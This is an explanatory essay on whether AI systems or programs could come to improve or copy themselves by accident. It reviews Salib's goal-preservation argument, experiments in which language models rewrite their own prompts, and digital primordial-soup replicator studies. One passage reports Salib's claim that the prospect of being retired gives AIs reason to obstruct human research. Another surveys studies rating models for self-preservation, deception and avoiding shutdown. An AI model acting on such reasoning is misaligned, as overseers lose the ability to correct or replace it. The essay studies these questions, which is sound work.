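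An AI may be unable to pass its goal on to its successor. Salib describes a system that makes paper clips and earns credit only for the clips it makes. If it gives a more capable successor the same rule, the successor earns credit only for its own clips, and the two compete for metal. The original could instead have both systems earn credit from one shared objective function, but this fails if training has taught the original to value something slightly different from its official objective. Salib cites an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it collected every key. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Similarly, a paper-clip system might have come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same objective, might come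 to value casting it. The successor would then be a failure by the original's standard. The original can't simply copy its real goal either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

Salib argues that whether an AI acts on this reasoning depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version.

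- If recognising the risk comes first, the AI waits until it can both improve itself and align the result.
- If alignment comes first, the AI improves itself as soon as it can and never needs to pause.
- If self-improvement comes first, the AI begins at once. It stops when it recognises the risk, unless it has solved alignment by then.

He expects AIs to gain these abilities in order of difficulty, first recognising the risk, then improving themselves and finally solving alignment. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

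The ordering rests on the claim that any system able to improve itself must already understand enough to see the danger. Salib makes this easier to defend by excluding improvement by fluke and narrow tools that improve AI code without any awareness of having goals. He calls such tools a serious danger but says they aren't self-improving in the sense he means. These exclusions matter for the claim about the new component because Salib's argument doesn't apply to a planner that improves its own code by editing and testing copies of its search routine, with no grasp of any risk.

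The planner can also avoid this problem because its goal is a readable function that adds up distances, and a new search routine can leave that function untouched. Salib accepts that his point about unreadable goals applies to current machine learning, not to every possible AI. His argument is strongest for a neural network that retrains its own weights. It is weaker for an agent that changes only the program around a frozen model, because any goals encoded in the weights stay the same.

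The forum discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for very rapid self-improvement) offers further replies. An AI slightly more capable than people could inspect itself more closely than we can inspect it, and it could experiment on copies before committing to a change. It could also run on better hardware without changing how it thinks. Salib regards a hardware upgrade as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, though he suspects that even a large gain in speed could change a system's priorities.

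Another point in the discussion is that extra power may be worth some risk to the goal. Suppose a successor would achieve *k* times as much of the goal as the original if it kept the goal, and nothing if it lost it. If *p* is the probability that it keeps the goal, building it gives a better expected result when *p* × *k* > 1. For a tenfold gain, a probability just above 10% is enough. For a 5% gain, the original needs to be more than 95% sure. Fear that a successor will lose the goal is therefore a stronger argument against small improvements, which are often also the easiest to check, than against large ones. Remaining unchanged is also risky. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once better ones exist, and sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is at least as strong a reason for an AI to accept a risky upgrade.

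An AI can lose its goal by editing itself, even if it never builds a successor. The chess program in Everitt and colleagues' paper edits only itself and loses its goal completely. Salib, commenting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, similarly says that an AI that edits itself may turn into something with other goals, and that the new version wouldn't want to change back. Some people think the problem disappears when an AI edits itself instead of building a successor. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* takes this view, on the grounds that no second system exists to have different goals, but the chess program is a counterexample.

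The argument also requires an AI to act on a risk it can describe. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI should be wary of a more capable one. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as expecting systems that could design, build and train more capable ones, but a company's forecast doesn't show what such systems would choose to do. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and helping with this work on request doesn't look like the reluctance Salib predicts. The forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues for such reluctance but concedes that its case is unlikely to be enough for current systems, which lack agency and have limited autonomy.

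### What current models do without a goal

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closest to testing unprompted self-improvement. Stroganov gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, try it out in conversations with itself, adopt it, or declare that it had finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, Stroganov assigned no goal and told the model that nobody was asking it to improve itself and that it could stop immediately.

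No model left its prompt empty. The 18 runs without a goal produced 134 new prompts, about seven per run. This may not reflect Omohundro's drive, because the set-up gave the models little else to do. Their tools were for drafting, testing and adopting new versions of themselves, and developers train models to use the tools they are given. The models also changed only text, not their code or weights.

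When the models stopped gives a better clue to why they rewrote themselves. If they did it because better prompts served some goal, assigning a goal should have made a large difference. Stroganov found that it usually mattered less than which model was running. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, with or without a goal. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and when Stroganov extended one of them by hand, it was still elaborating its prompt at the 101st version. The clearest exception was Grok-4, which settled when it had no goal but not when the instructions asked for a better version of itself. Habits from training seem to explain these differences better than any calculation of benefit.

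The models also didn't stop for Salib's reason. Claude Opus 4.5 typically finished within three rounds and wrote that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". It didn't mention a successor that might turn against it, though a model's stated reason isn't always the cause of what it does. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts of all six models, even after 100 revisions. Stroganov cautions that this measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. None of the six models dates from 2026, so newer ones may act differently.

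When someone does ask for improvement, the goal can be less stable. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes agents that improve a problem-solving program over many sessions, each guided by a stated set of values. When the agents could revise these values, the best-performing sets got worse and the worst-performing ones got better. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would protect its values. However, the agents in this study had permission to change theirs, and those values were more about how to work than what to achieve.

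*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language model to rate other models' answers for signs of a broader range of unrequested goals, such as self-preservation, gathering resources, deception and avoiding shutdown. The rater's instructions don't list rewriting one's own code as an example. A direct test would give an agent an ordinary job and write access to its own source files, without mentioning improvement, and count how often it edited those files to do the job better. Agents have taken other unrequested actions, but that alone doesn't show that they would choose to rewrite themselves.

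## Experiments in which random programs begin to rewrite each other

Code can start to rewrite other code without having a goal. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with random bytes and ran them as programs that could overwrite each other. In many runs, self-replicators (programs that write working copies of themselves elsewhere in memory) appeared and took over. Two earlier systems, Tierra and Avida, started from a hand-written self-replicator, so they couldn't show how a first one might arise.

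This bears on the route planner because the planner has no generator for code. If the new component doesn't supply one, chance has to.

### The soup

The experiment starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In every round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as a single 128-byte program. It reads at most 8,192 characters before stopping, then cuts the string back into two halves and returns both to the pool, which the researchers call a soup. The standard runs also change bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%. Nothing scores the programs or rewards them for copying.

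The programs are in BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Of the 256 values a byte can take, ten are instructions, zero serves to end loops, and the other 245 do nothing. A running program keeps track of three places on the string: the instruction it has reached, a read head and a write head. Five of the instructions are enough to build a self-replicator:

| Instruction | Effect |
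|---|---|
| `>` | move the read head one place right |
| `{` | move the write head one place left |
| `.` | copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
| `[` | if the byte at the read head is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | if the byte at the read head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

The remaining five move the heads the other way, copy in the other direction, and add or subtract 1.

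Code and data share one string, so a copy instruction can overwrite code, either the program's own or its partner's. Every program in the soup therefore has two things the planner lacks: a computer that will run whatever code the program writes, and a joined string with no protected parts.

### One replicator, step by step

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a self-replicator from one of their runs and tidied it by grouping its instructions together and blanking out the bytes that did nothing. It has eight instructions at each end:

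```
[[{.>]-]     (48 blank characters)     ]-]>.{[[
```

When this program is the left-hand member of a pair, it runs as follows.

1. Both heads start on the first character. That character isn't zero, so the program passes the two opening brackets.
2. `{` moves the write head one place left. The string wraps round, so the write head lands on the last character of the partner.
3. `.` copies the replicator's first character there.
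4. `>` moves the read head on to the second character.
5. `]` tests that character, finds that it isn't zero, and jumps back to the inner `[`. The program then repeats steps 2 to 5.

Each pass through the loop copies one character, so 64 passes, or about 256 steps, overwrite the whole partner. The read head moves right while the write head moves left, so the copy comes out backwards, but it is still identical to the original because the program is a palindrome. The eight instructions at the right-hand end never run in the original, but the reversal turns them into the working loop at the front of the copy.

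The loop then continues past the middle of the string. It reads from the copy and writes to the original, replacing each character with an identical one, until it reaches the step limit. This program doesn't need to store a template of itself, as a quine does, because it can read its own bytes directly.

The researchers tracked one run by giving every character in the soup a tag that recorded where it came from, about eight million tags in total. The first self-replicator appeared around round 2,355 but couldn't cope with zero bytes, which end its loop. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a different family of replicators took over the soup.

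### How often it happens

The 2024 experiments had no direct test for a self-replicator, so the researchers looked for signs that one had taken over. They used a measure that they call high-order entropy, which in practice is

variety of the individual bytes − compressed size of the soup per byte

with both terms in bits. Random bytes are varied but don't compress, so the two terms nearly cancel. If one program has filled the soup with copies of itself, the bytes may still be varied, but the soup compresses to almost nothing and the measure jumps.

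They made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

| Kind of run | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pairing pattern | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start, short | 128 | 0.3% (3 runs) |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that few soups contain a self-replicator from the beginning. A replicator can spread within their 128 rounds, but only three soups in 1,000 were taken over. Some early replicators would have died out first, because a lone replicator is the right-hand member of its pair half the time, and the code on the left may destroy it. The runs with a planted replicator allow a rough correction. If 22% of replicators survive to take over, three takeovers imply that about 14 soups in 1,000 (1.4%) had a replicator at or near the start, far below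 40%.

Random mutation isn't necessary either. In the runs without it, every change to the soup came from programs overwriting themselves and each other, and takeovers were slightly more common. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-modification is the main reason replicators arise.

However, a long run of 16,000 rounds includes about a billion pairings if every program takes part once a round. Even so, 60% of the long runs ended without a takeover.

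### A language in which it never happened

The researchers also tried other languages. In their version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, a single byte can copy itself onto the partner program, and self-replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Programs that copy their whole length soon developed from these one-byte replicators. Self-replicators also arose on a software imitation of the Z80 microprocessor. The early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack. Later ones used the chip's instruction for copying a block of memory, and these displaced the early ones.

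In SUBLEQ, however, no self-replicator ever arose from a random start. The language can express any computation with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. But the shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it is 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which 25 bytes are enough. No self-replicator arose there either, and the soup was still almost uniformly random after billions of executions.

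When the researchers planted a self-replicator in either of these soups, it often took over quickly. The soups could therefore sustain a replicator, but none arose on its own. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the replicator's length matters a great deal, though they don't expect it to be the only factor. In Forth, fragments of a replicator already do some copying, which gives replication a way to start that SUBLEQ seems to lack.

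This is the more relevant case for ordinary software. The planner's program file is far longer than 64 bytes, and nothing suggests that a working code generator for it would be as short as a copying loop in BFF.

### Whether interaction does the searching

The 2024 result leaves open how much the programs' interaction contributes to finding the first replicator, as opposed to spreading it. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, July 2026), a re-analysis by a team that includes two of the original authors, separates finding a replicator from spreading it with a direct test for self-replication. The test runs a program next to random bytes, then runs its output next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. It does this in several independent chains and counts the positions at which the results agree. A program that scores at least 48 out of 64 counts as a self-replicator, even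 if it never spreads.

They then compared the soup with methods that involve no interaction at all and simply draw new programs at random:

| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator | Speed relative to the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 | 1 |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29,000,000 | 0.17 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 2.9 |
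| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 | 11 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 |

(The paper's text gives the last advantage as about 25, but its counts give 53.) The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads exactly one program-length apart, so a program copies itself into the right place without having to line up the heads.

These counts come from a dialect of BFF in which copying is easier because the one copy instruction also moves the read head. They can't be compared directly with the 16,000 rounds of the 2024 runs, but Knierim and colleagues report very similar results in other dialects.

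Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation for a fairer comparison, because drawing a whole new program changes nearly every byte, while an interaction in this soup changes only one or two bytes in a hundred. When they changed one byte in 50 at each step and chose all values equally often, they had to test 200 million programs, 40 times as many as in the soup. With the best mix of bytes, they needed only 520,000, about a tenth as many as in the soup, so the mix of bytes makes far more difference than whether the programs interact.

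Knierim and colleagues found that a simple random process, if someone tunes it, finds self-replicators at least as well as interaction does, so interaction has no special power to find them. But the tuning matters when asking what can arise undesigned, because a person had to know which bytes were instructions and why 64 would be useful to build the 94,000-program method. The soup had no such help, and it was about six times faster than blind sampling, which had none either. Part of that advantage may come from the programs changing the mix of bytes as they run, since sampling from the soup's own mix was also much better than sampling evenly.

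They also tested whether replicators form by combining smaller pieces. They defined a merger as a copy of neighbouring bytes that had not travelled together before, and cancelled any interaction that stacked mergers beyond a set depth. Even a limit of two slowed the search only somewhat. When all copying was forbidden, programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1. A self-replicator still emerged in 40% of runs, though this took 50 million rounds. Blocking mergers, however, stopped replicators from taking over.

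That weakens one popular reading of the experiments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's event page for *What Is Intelligence?*, a 2025 book by Agüera y Arcas, experiments in artificial life suggest that symbiogenesis, the merging of separate entities into a new one, can play a central role in evolution. Knierim and colleagues still think biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer regard interaction in BFF as a good model of recombination.

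The 2024 finding still holds. Self-replicators arise from random bytes without anyone aiming for them, and once one exists, interaction lets it spread.

### Adding tasks from outside

Experiments on a soup of programs without a goal can't show whether self-copying and useful work could arise together. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave the programs a task. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs running on emulated Z80 processors and divided them into 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, from simple ones such as *n* + 1 to cubics such as *n*³ + *n*² + *n*.

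Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three whole numbers between 0 and 15. A program that got all three right interacted with probability 1, minus a small penalty for the number of steps it used. Any other program interacted with probability 0.3. Passing the test didn't copy a program, so if one calculated perfectly but couldn't copy itself, a self-copying neighbour would eventually overwrite it.

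Over a million rounds, programs that did both filled many of the groups. Solutions appeared for the linear polynomials in the large majority of runs, for the quadratics in roughly 50–60%, and for the cubics in 4–7%.

The earliest replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, which left none for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. That number recovered only when replicators based on the Z80's block-copy instruction took over, because they need just a few bytes and leave the rest free. These compact replicators also came to dominate when there were no tasks, since they withstand mutation better, but the tasks made the takeover considerably faster.

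In a control experiment, the system copied each program exactly, so programs did not need their own copying code. Solutions to the quadratics appeared in more than 96% of runs on average, and solutions to the cubics in 21–31%. Having to discover self-replication made the harder calculations less likely to appear.

Most of what looks like the pursuit of a goal came from the selection rule. Cicala and colleagues chose the polynomials, wrote the test and set the reward for a correct answer, so they provided an evaluator and connected it to a goal. The code for copying and calculating, however, arose without a designer.

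They also arranged the groups so that solutions to easy tasks could lead to solutions to harder ones. About 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, which let code for a simple polynomial reach a group working on a more difficult one. Without this exchange, no group got beyond linear polynomials. Giving the whole population one task at a time didn't help much, even when programs earned partial credit for nearly correct answers.

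In some runs, programs copied themselves when paired with a partner but skipped the copying during the test, where it would only have used up steps. This could easily pass for awareness, but no program had to represent what a test was. The system put the test number in a particular register, a small storage slot in the processor, and set that register to zero at all other times. The programs contained a jump that depended on whether the register held zero, and selection had kept that jump because it saved steps.

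A follow-up paper, *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, September 2026), gives each program 24 units of energy a round, and each instruction uses one. An added instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Self-replicators again arose from random bytes, and in the main experiments they made little use of STEAL. Jha and colleagues also tried giving programs energy for solving small sums. The scarcer free energy was, the more sums the programs solved.

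Jha and colleagues write that "nothing in our substrate is designed by hand," which is a fair description of the programs, but people designed the energy rules, the STEAL instruction and the rewards for sums. They also acknowledge that their programs can read and overwrite a partner's memory without restriction, which many real systems prevent. An ordinary operating system keeps the planner's memory separate from that of other programs, so even a working self-replicator in another program couldn't reach the planner this way.

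### Whether being able to compute anything is enough

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that some systems able to carry out every possible computation cannot support self-replication, even in principle.

They work with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states, and all the cells change together at each step according to a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its neighbours. Cotler and colleagues distinguish two ways for such a system to be universal:

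- A locally universal automaton can host a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, within a finite region that grows as the computation needs more room.
- A globally universal automaton can imitate every other cellular automaton of the same or a lower dimension, in such a way that local interactions stay local.

Self-replicators can exist in any globally universal automaton, because it can simulate another automaton that contains them. Local universality, which is closer to what people usually mean by "able to compute anything", does not guarantee that self-replicators can exist.

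The proof by Cotler and colleagues uses an example, a one-dimensional automaton with heads that move along a line of cells, reading and writing symbols as a Turing machine does. Each head leaves an arrow in every cell it visits to record which way it went. A head halts if it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. A head with the line to itself can still run any program, but heads can't exchange information or take control of one another, so a working head can never produce more working heads.

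The test used to rule out self-replication is a minimal condition that any serious self-replicator must meet. A pattern of limited size must change over at least two steps and then produce arbitrarily many copies, all of which behave in the same way. The automaton with isolated heads provably contains no such pattern.

A natural objection is that every general-purpose language has quines. Cotler and colleagues reply that a quine copies only a description of itself and doesn't make another machine to read it, just as a printer that prints its own blueprint hasn't built a second printer.

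The same point limits what the soups demonstrate. A program in the soup copies 64 bytes, and the interpreter, the software that carries out each instruction, is already there to run them. Cotler and colleagues describe replicators of this kind as mainly copying a description, while the host system does the construction. This is a weaker achievement than it first appears, but real programs, including computer viruses, also rely on an existing system to run them.

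Self-replicators exist in SUBLEQ but are hard to find by chance, while none exist in the automaton with isolated heads. Writing the planner in a general-purpose language therefore doesn't show that it could copy or rewrite itself in the environment where it runs, let alone that it is likely to.

### Copying without a goal

None of the programs in these experiments represents a goal. The traced replicator doesn't predict what its loop will do or compare it with another loop. It remains in the soup because it copies itself. Replication without a goal isn't self-programming, and a self-replicator that works perfectly doesn't produce new code. New code appears in the soup only when a copy contains an error, a mutation occurs or one program partly overwrites another.

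None of them becomes general either. Agüera y Arcas did argue, in an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that once machines can replicate through computation, "you have a general-purpose computing device". This may be true of the system in which the replicators run. BFF and the Z80 can both run a wide range of programs, but that doesn't make the programs general, just as the route planner isn't general because it runs on a general-purpose computer. The individual replicators are extremely narrow. The one traced above only copies, and the programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment calculate one polynomial each. Cotler and colleagues also mention Langton's loops, small patterns in a cellular automaton that replicate in a non-trivial way but can't do general computation.

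A self-replicator would probably be a fault in the planner. Selection in a soup favours whatever copies itself, regardless of what it destroys. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, the early replicators spread at the expense of programs that had been solving their tasks. If a copying loop arose in the planner's memory and had permission to write there, it would overwrite the search routine, among other things, and the planner could no longer produce routes for the vans.

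## How to estimate the odds of an accidental assembly

Self-replicators arose by chance in about 40% of the standard soup runs and in none of the SUBLEQ runs, so saying that code "could arise by chance" means little without a number. A useful number is the missing information, which is how many more bits of correct code a search must find, beyond what is already present, before a behaviour works.

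### The formula

Suppose a search draws candidate programs at random, with every candidate equally likely. If there are *N* candidates and *W* of them work, then

missing information *I* = −log₂(*W* / *N*)

If one candidate in eight works, three bits are missing, because 8 = 2³. Each draw succeeds with probability *W* / *N* = 1 / 2ᴵ, so the search takes 2ᴵ draws on average, and each additional missing bit doubles that average. Ten missing bits take about a thousand draws, 20 take about a million and 30 take about a billion. The probability of at least one success is about 63% after 2ᴵ draws and about 10% after a tenth as many.

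Szostak proposed this measure for biological molecules in 2003, and Adami and LaBar applied it to computer programs in *From Entropy to Information* (2015). They use an example to show why a program's length is a poor guide to the odds of assembling it by accident. In the example, a string of letters works if it contains the word "origins". Only one of the roughly 8 billion seven-letter strings works, which is 33 bits. A string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could start, so about one in 8 million works. That is only 23 bits, even though there are vastly more strings of that length.

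### Counting the programs that work

The best measurements come from Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Its language has 26 instructions, so each freely chosen instruction carries 4.7 bits. To replicate, a program must reserve memory, copy itself there and split off the copy.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found that 914 replicate. They found no replicators with seven instructions. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, tested all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions. Adami and LaBar sampled longer programs at random. The table lists these counts alongside results from Knierim and colleagues' random sampling in BFF, the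 language used in the soups.

| Programs | Share that replicate | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions (all) | 914 of 209 billion | 27.8 bits |
| Avida, 9 instructions (all) | 36,171 of 5.43 trillion | 27.2 bits |
| Avida, 15 instructions (sample) | 58 of 1 billion | 24.0 bits |
| Avida, 30 instructions (sample) | 106 of 1 billion | 23.2 bits |
| Avida, 100 instructions (sample) | 17 of 300 million | 24.1 bits |
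| BFF, 64 bytes, all values equally likely | 1 in 29 million | 24.8 bits |
| BFF, 64 bytes, best mix of values | 1 in 94,000 | 16.5 bits |

An estimate based on length alone would make a 15-instruction replicator seem far less likely than it is. One particular program of that length takes 70.5 bits to specify, and a search at a billion tries a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Random sampling found 58 replicators in a billion tries because many positions in a 15-instruction replicator can hold almost any instruction.

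Avida's designers seem to have estimated the odds from program length. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports that they assumed replicators were too rare to find at random, so they wrote the first one by hand. They may have been right at the time, because the odds depend on the instruction set, which has changed since 1993.

The figure stops falling somewhere between 30 and 100 instructions. Adami and LaBar suggest that some instructions may prevent replication wherever they occur, and a longer program is more likely to contain one. If so, the information needed for replication includes which instructions to leave out.

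### How a component supplies bits

The formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely. Adami and LaBar dropped this assumption with what they call a biased typewriter, which types common letters more often than rare ones. With all letters equally likely, a billion random seven-letter strings did not include "origins". When they used the letter frequencies of English, they expected the word about 1.5 times in a billion strings and found it twice. The bias supplied between three and four of the 33 bits needed to specify the word.

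They then did the same with programs, counting how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators of 15 instructions and drawing a billion new programs in those proportions. This time 14,495 replicated, about 250 times as many, and the missing information fell from 24.0 bits to 16.1. Their formula had predicted only about 81 times as many. They think it fell short partly because it ignores how instructions depend on each other.

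Adami and LaBar derived the eight bits from replicators they already had. A bias helps only if it resembles working code, and one that left out the instruction for splitting off a copy would never produce a replicator. Even a good bias may work less well in another setting. When they searched for eight-instruction replicators using the proportions from 15-instruction ones, they found about 16 per 100 million programs, compared with 230 when they used the proportions from eight-instruction replicators.

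A new instruction can supply far more information than a change in frequencies can. Adami and LaBar remark that replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". If one of the 26 instructions had that meaning and nothing else interfered, about 44% of random 15-instruction programs would contain it, and the missing information would fall from 24 bits to about 1.2. A designer would have put the other 23 bits or so into the instruction's definition.

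A component added to a program works in the same way. If a library offers one command that edits a routine, tests the result and returns the best version, the library's makers have already supplied most of the required bits. Only the code that connects the command to the program has to arise by chance.

### The missing line

Suppose the delivery firm installs such a library, but no line of the route planner uses it. One line would be enough:

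```
planner.search = improve(search, distance)
```

This line passes the search routine to the library, with the distance function as the score, and replaces the old routine with the improved one for as long as the planner runs. The line has ten tokens, counting each name, bracket and punctuation mark as one. If each token is one of 64 possibilities, each carries 6 bits, because 64 = 2⁶.

| Missing tokens | Missing information | Average number of tries | Time at a billion tries a second |
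|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 bits | about 262,000 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 20 | 120 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ | about 3 billion times the age of the universe |

The three-token case would arise if someone had already written the line but left blank the names of its three routines: the one to replace, the one to edit and the one that gives the score.

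These figures assume that only one line works. If *K* different lines would work, the missing information falls by log₂ *K* bits. With a thousand working variants, the ten-token case is missing about 50 bits and takes about 13 days. With a million, it is missing about 40 bits and takes about 19 minutes. The number of variants is often the least certain part of the estimate and the one that matters most. In Avida, it accounts for the whole difference between 70.5 bits and 24.0 bits.

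Ordinary programming languages probably tolerate errors less than Avida's, where any string of instructions will at least run. In most languages, one misplaced bracket stops the whole file from running, much like the Avida instruction that prevents replication wherever it occurs. A line padded with random tokens therefore rarely works.

A billion tries a second is also too fast for testing a planner, though it is plausible for tiny programs on many processors. At half an hour a test, even the three-token search would last about 15 years. A normal planner does no such search, because nothing writes random tokens into its source file and runs the result. If a fault put new random names in the three blanks once a day, the average wait for the right combination would be about 700 years.

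### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each try is independent of the ones before it, which isn't true when a program changes a little at a time. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at each step, they had to test 950 million programs to find a replicator in BFF, about 33 times as many as with independent draws. Changing one or two bytes leaves a program nearly the same, so most of those tests were close to repeats.

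The odds also depend on the starting program, because working programs cluster. After setting aside duplicates, C G and Adami had 30,547 replicators of nine instructions, and 27,753 of them belonged to a single cluster linked by one-instruction changes. Of the 225 programs that differ from the most robust replicator by one instruction, 74 also replicate. That is about one in three, compared with one in 150 million among all programs of that length. The least robust replicator has no working neighbours. Multiplying the odds of separate edits can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low, because an edit may be harmless or may work only in combination with another.

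Keeping partial successes changes the odds far more. If the search could recognise and keep each correct token in the missing line, it would need about 64 tries per token, or 640 in total, instead of 10¹⁸. This works only if each step improves the score used to judge changes. A line with nine correct tokens out of ten usually does nothing useful, so a planner that judges changes by route length has no basis for keeping it.

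Experiments in Avida show that progress becomes much easier once a first success can be kept. Only 170 of three billion random programs were replicators, but when LaBar and colleagues let each of the 170 evolve for 1,000 generations, all but about 3% more than doubled their fitness. In a longer experiment that rewarded logical operations, each of the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long evolved at least one operation in at least one of its ten runs, while the hand-written replicator evolved any in only one of its ten.

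### Random changes to real software

Avida's programs are tiny, but ordinary software can also keep working after random changes. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested 22 programs, including real tools for compression, web serving and text search. They copied, deleted or swapped statements at random, but only in code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

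Weak tests could explain some of this, since a broken program passes if nothing checks the broken part. But four sorting programs tolerated 26.7% of changes on average, even though their tests covered all their code. The researchers examined 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. The variants differed most often in the spaces printed between the numbers. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also concludes that this tolerance is an inherent property of software.

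Harmless changes to a program can turn out to be useful. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 harmless variants of each without using any information about the bugs, and then ran a test they had held back. In eight of the programs, at least one variant had repaired the bug.

Software's tolerance of random changes makes accidental improvement more plausible, but it helps the planner only to a limited extent. Schulte and colleagues only rearranged statements that a program already had. Such changes could move or duplicate a call to a code-editing library, but they couldn't create one. Failures also accumulate unless something removes them. If each change has a 36.8% chance of being harmless, and the changes are independent, only about one planner in 22,000 would still work after ten of them. Schulte and colleagues reached working versions of a sorting program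 250 changes from the original, but they tested after every change and discarded the failures. An accident would also have to supply a way to test changes and keep the ones that work.

### Von Neumann's threshold

A small accidental success might matter a great deal if it could build on itself. In his lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann set out a design for a machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint, and ended by considering how complex a machine must be for this kind of success to build on itself.

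He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He gave no figure for the minimum.

The 24 to 28 bits of an Avida replicator measure self-replication, not self-programming. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that in lectures in 1949, von Neumann called bare self-replication trivial because crystals replicate without becoming more complex. His threshold concerned growth in complexity. Yampolskiy says that nobody knows how small the first self-improving program could be, and suggests that brute-force search might find it if it is very small.

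The formula gives a rough idea of how small a program would have to be to be assembled by accident. At a billion tries a second, one machine could cover about 55 bits in a year, and a million machines could cover about 75. Seventy-five bits is the information in fewer than ten characters of arbitrary text, although the program could be longer if most of it could vary freely.

### The computing needed to evolve intelligence

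The claim about the new component also requires the program to become generally intelligent. Evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence without a designer, so researchers have used it to estimate how much computing this might take. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that all living animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second.

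That range is very uncertain, even apart from its width of 13 orders of magnitude. Evolution wasn't aiming at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of its waste, perhaps saving 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But those savings depend on selecting for intelligence, which neither a planner that keeps shorter routes nor an accident does.

Evolving intelligence could also take far more search than our own history suggests. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so our existence alone doesn't show that evolution reliably produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is.

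Blind search can't account for what evolution achieved. By Baum's very rough estimate, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random draw, together they could have found at most about 133 bits of information. Adami and LaBar estimate that human DNA holds about half a billion bits of functional information. Nearly all of that must have come from keeping small successes and building on them, so a program that can't do this gains little from waiting longer.

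### When the guesses are not random

Every figure for the missing line is based on a generator that is equally likely to pick any token. For any generator, the chance of success on one try is the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates that work. When all tokens are equally likely, this is the share of possible candidates that work. It is higher for the biased typewriter, and Adami and LaBar point out that using the frequencies of letter pairs would raise it further. In English, "th" makes up 3.56% of letter pairs, compared with about 0.15% if all letters were equally likely.

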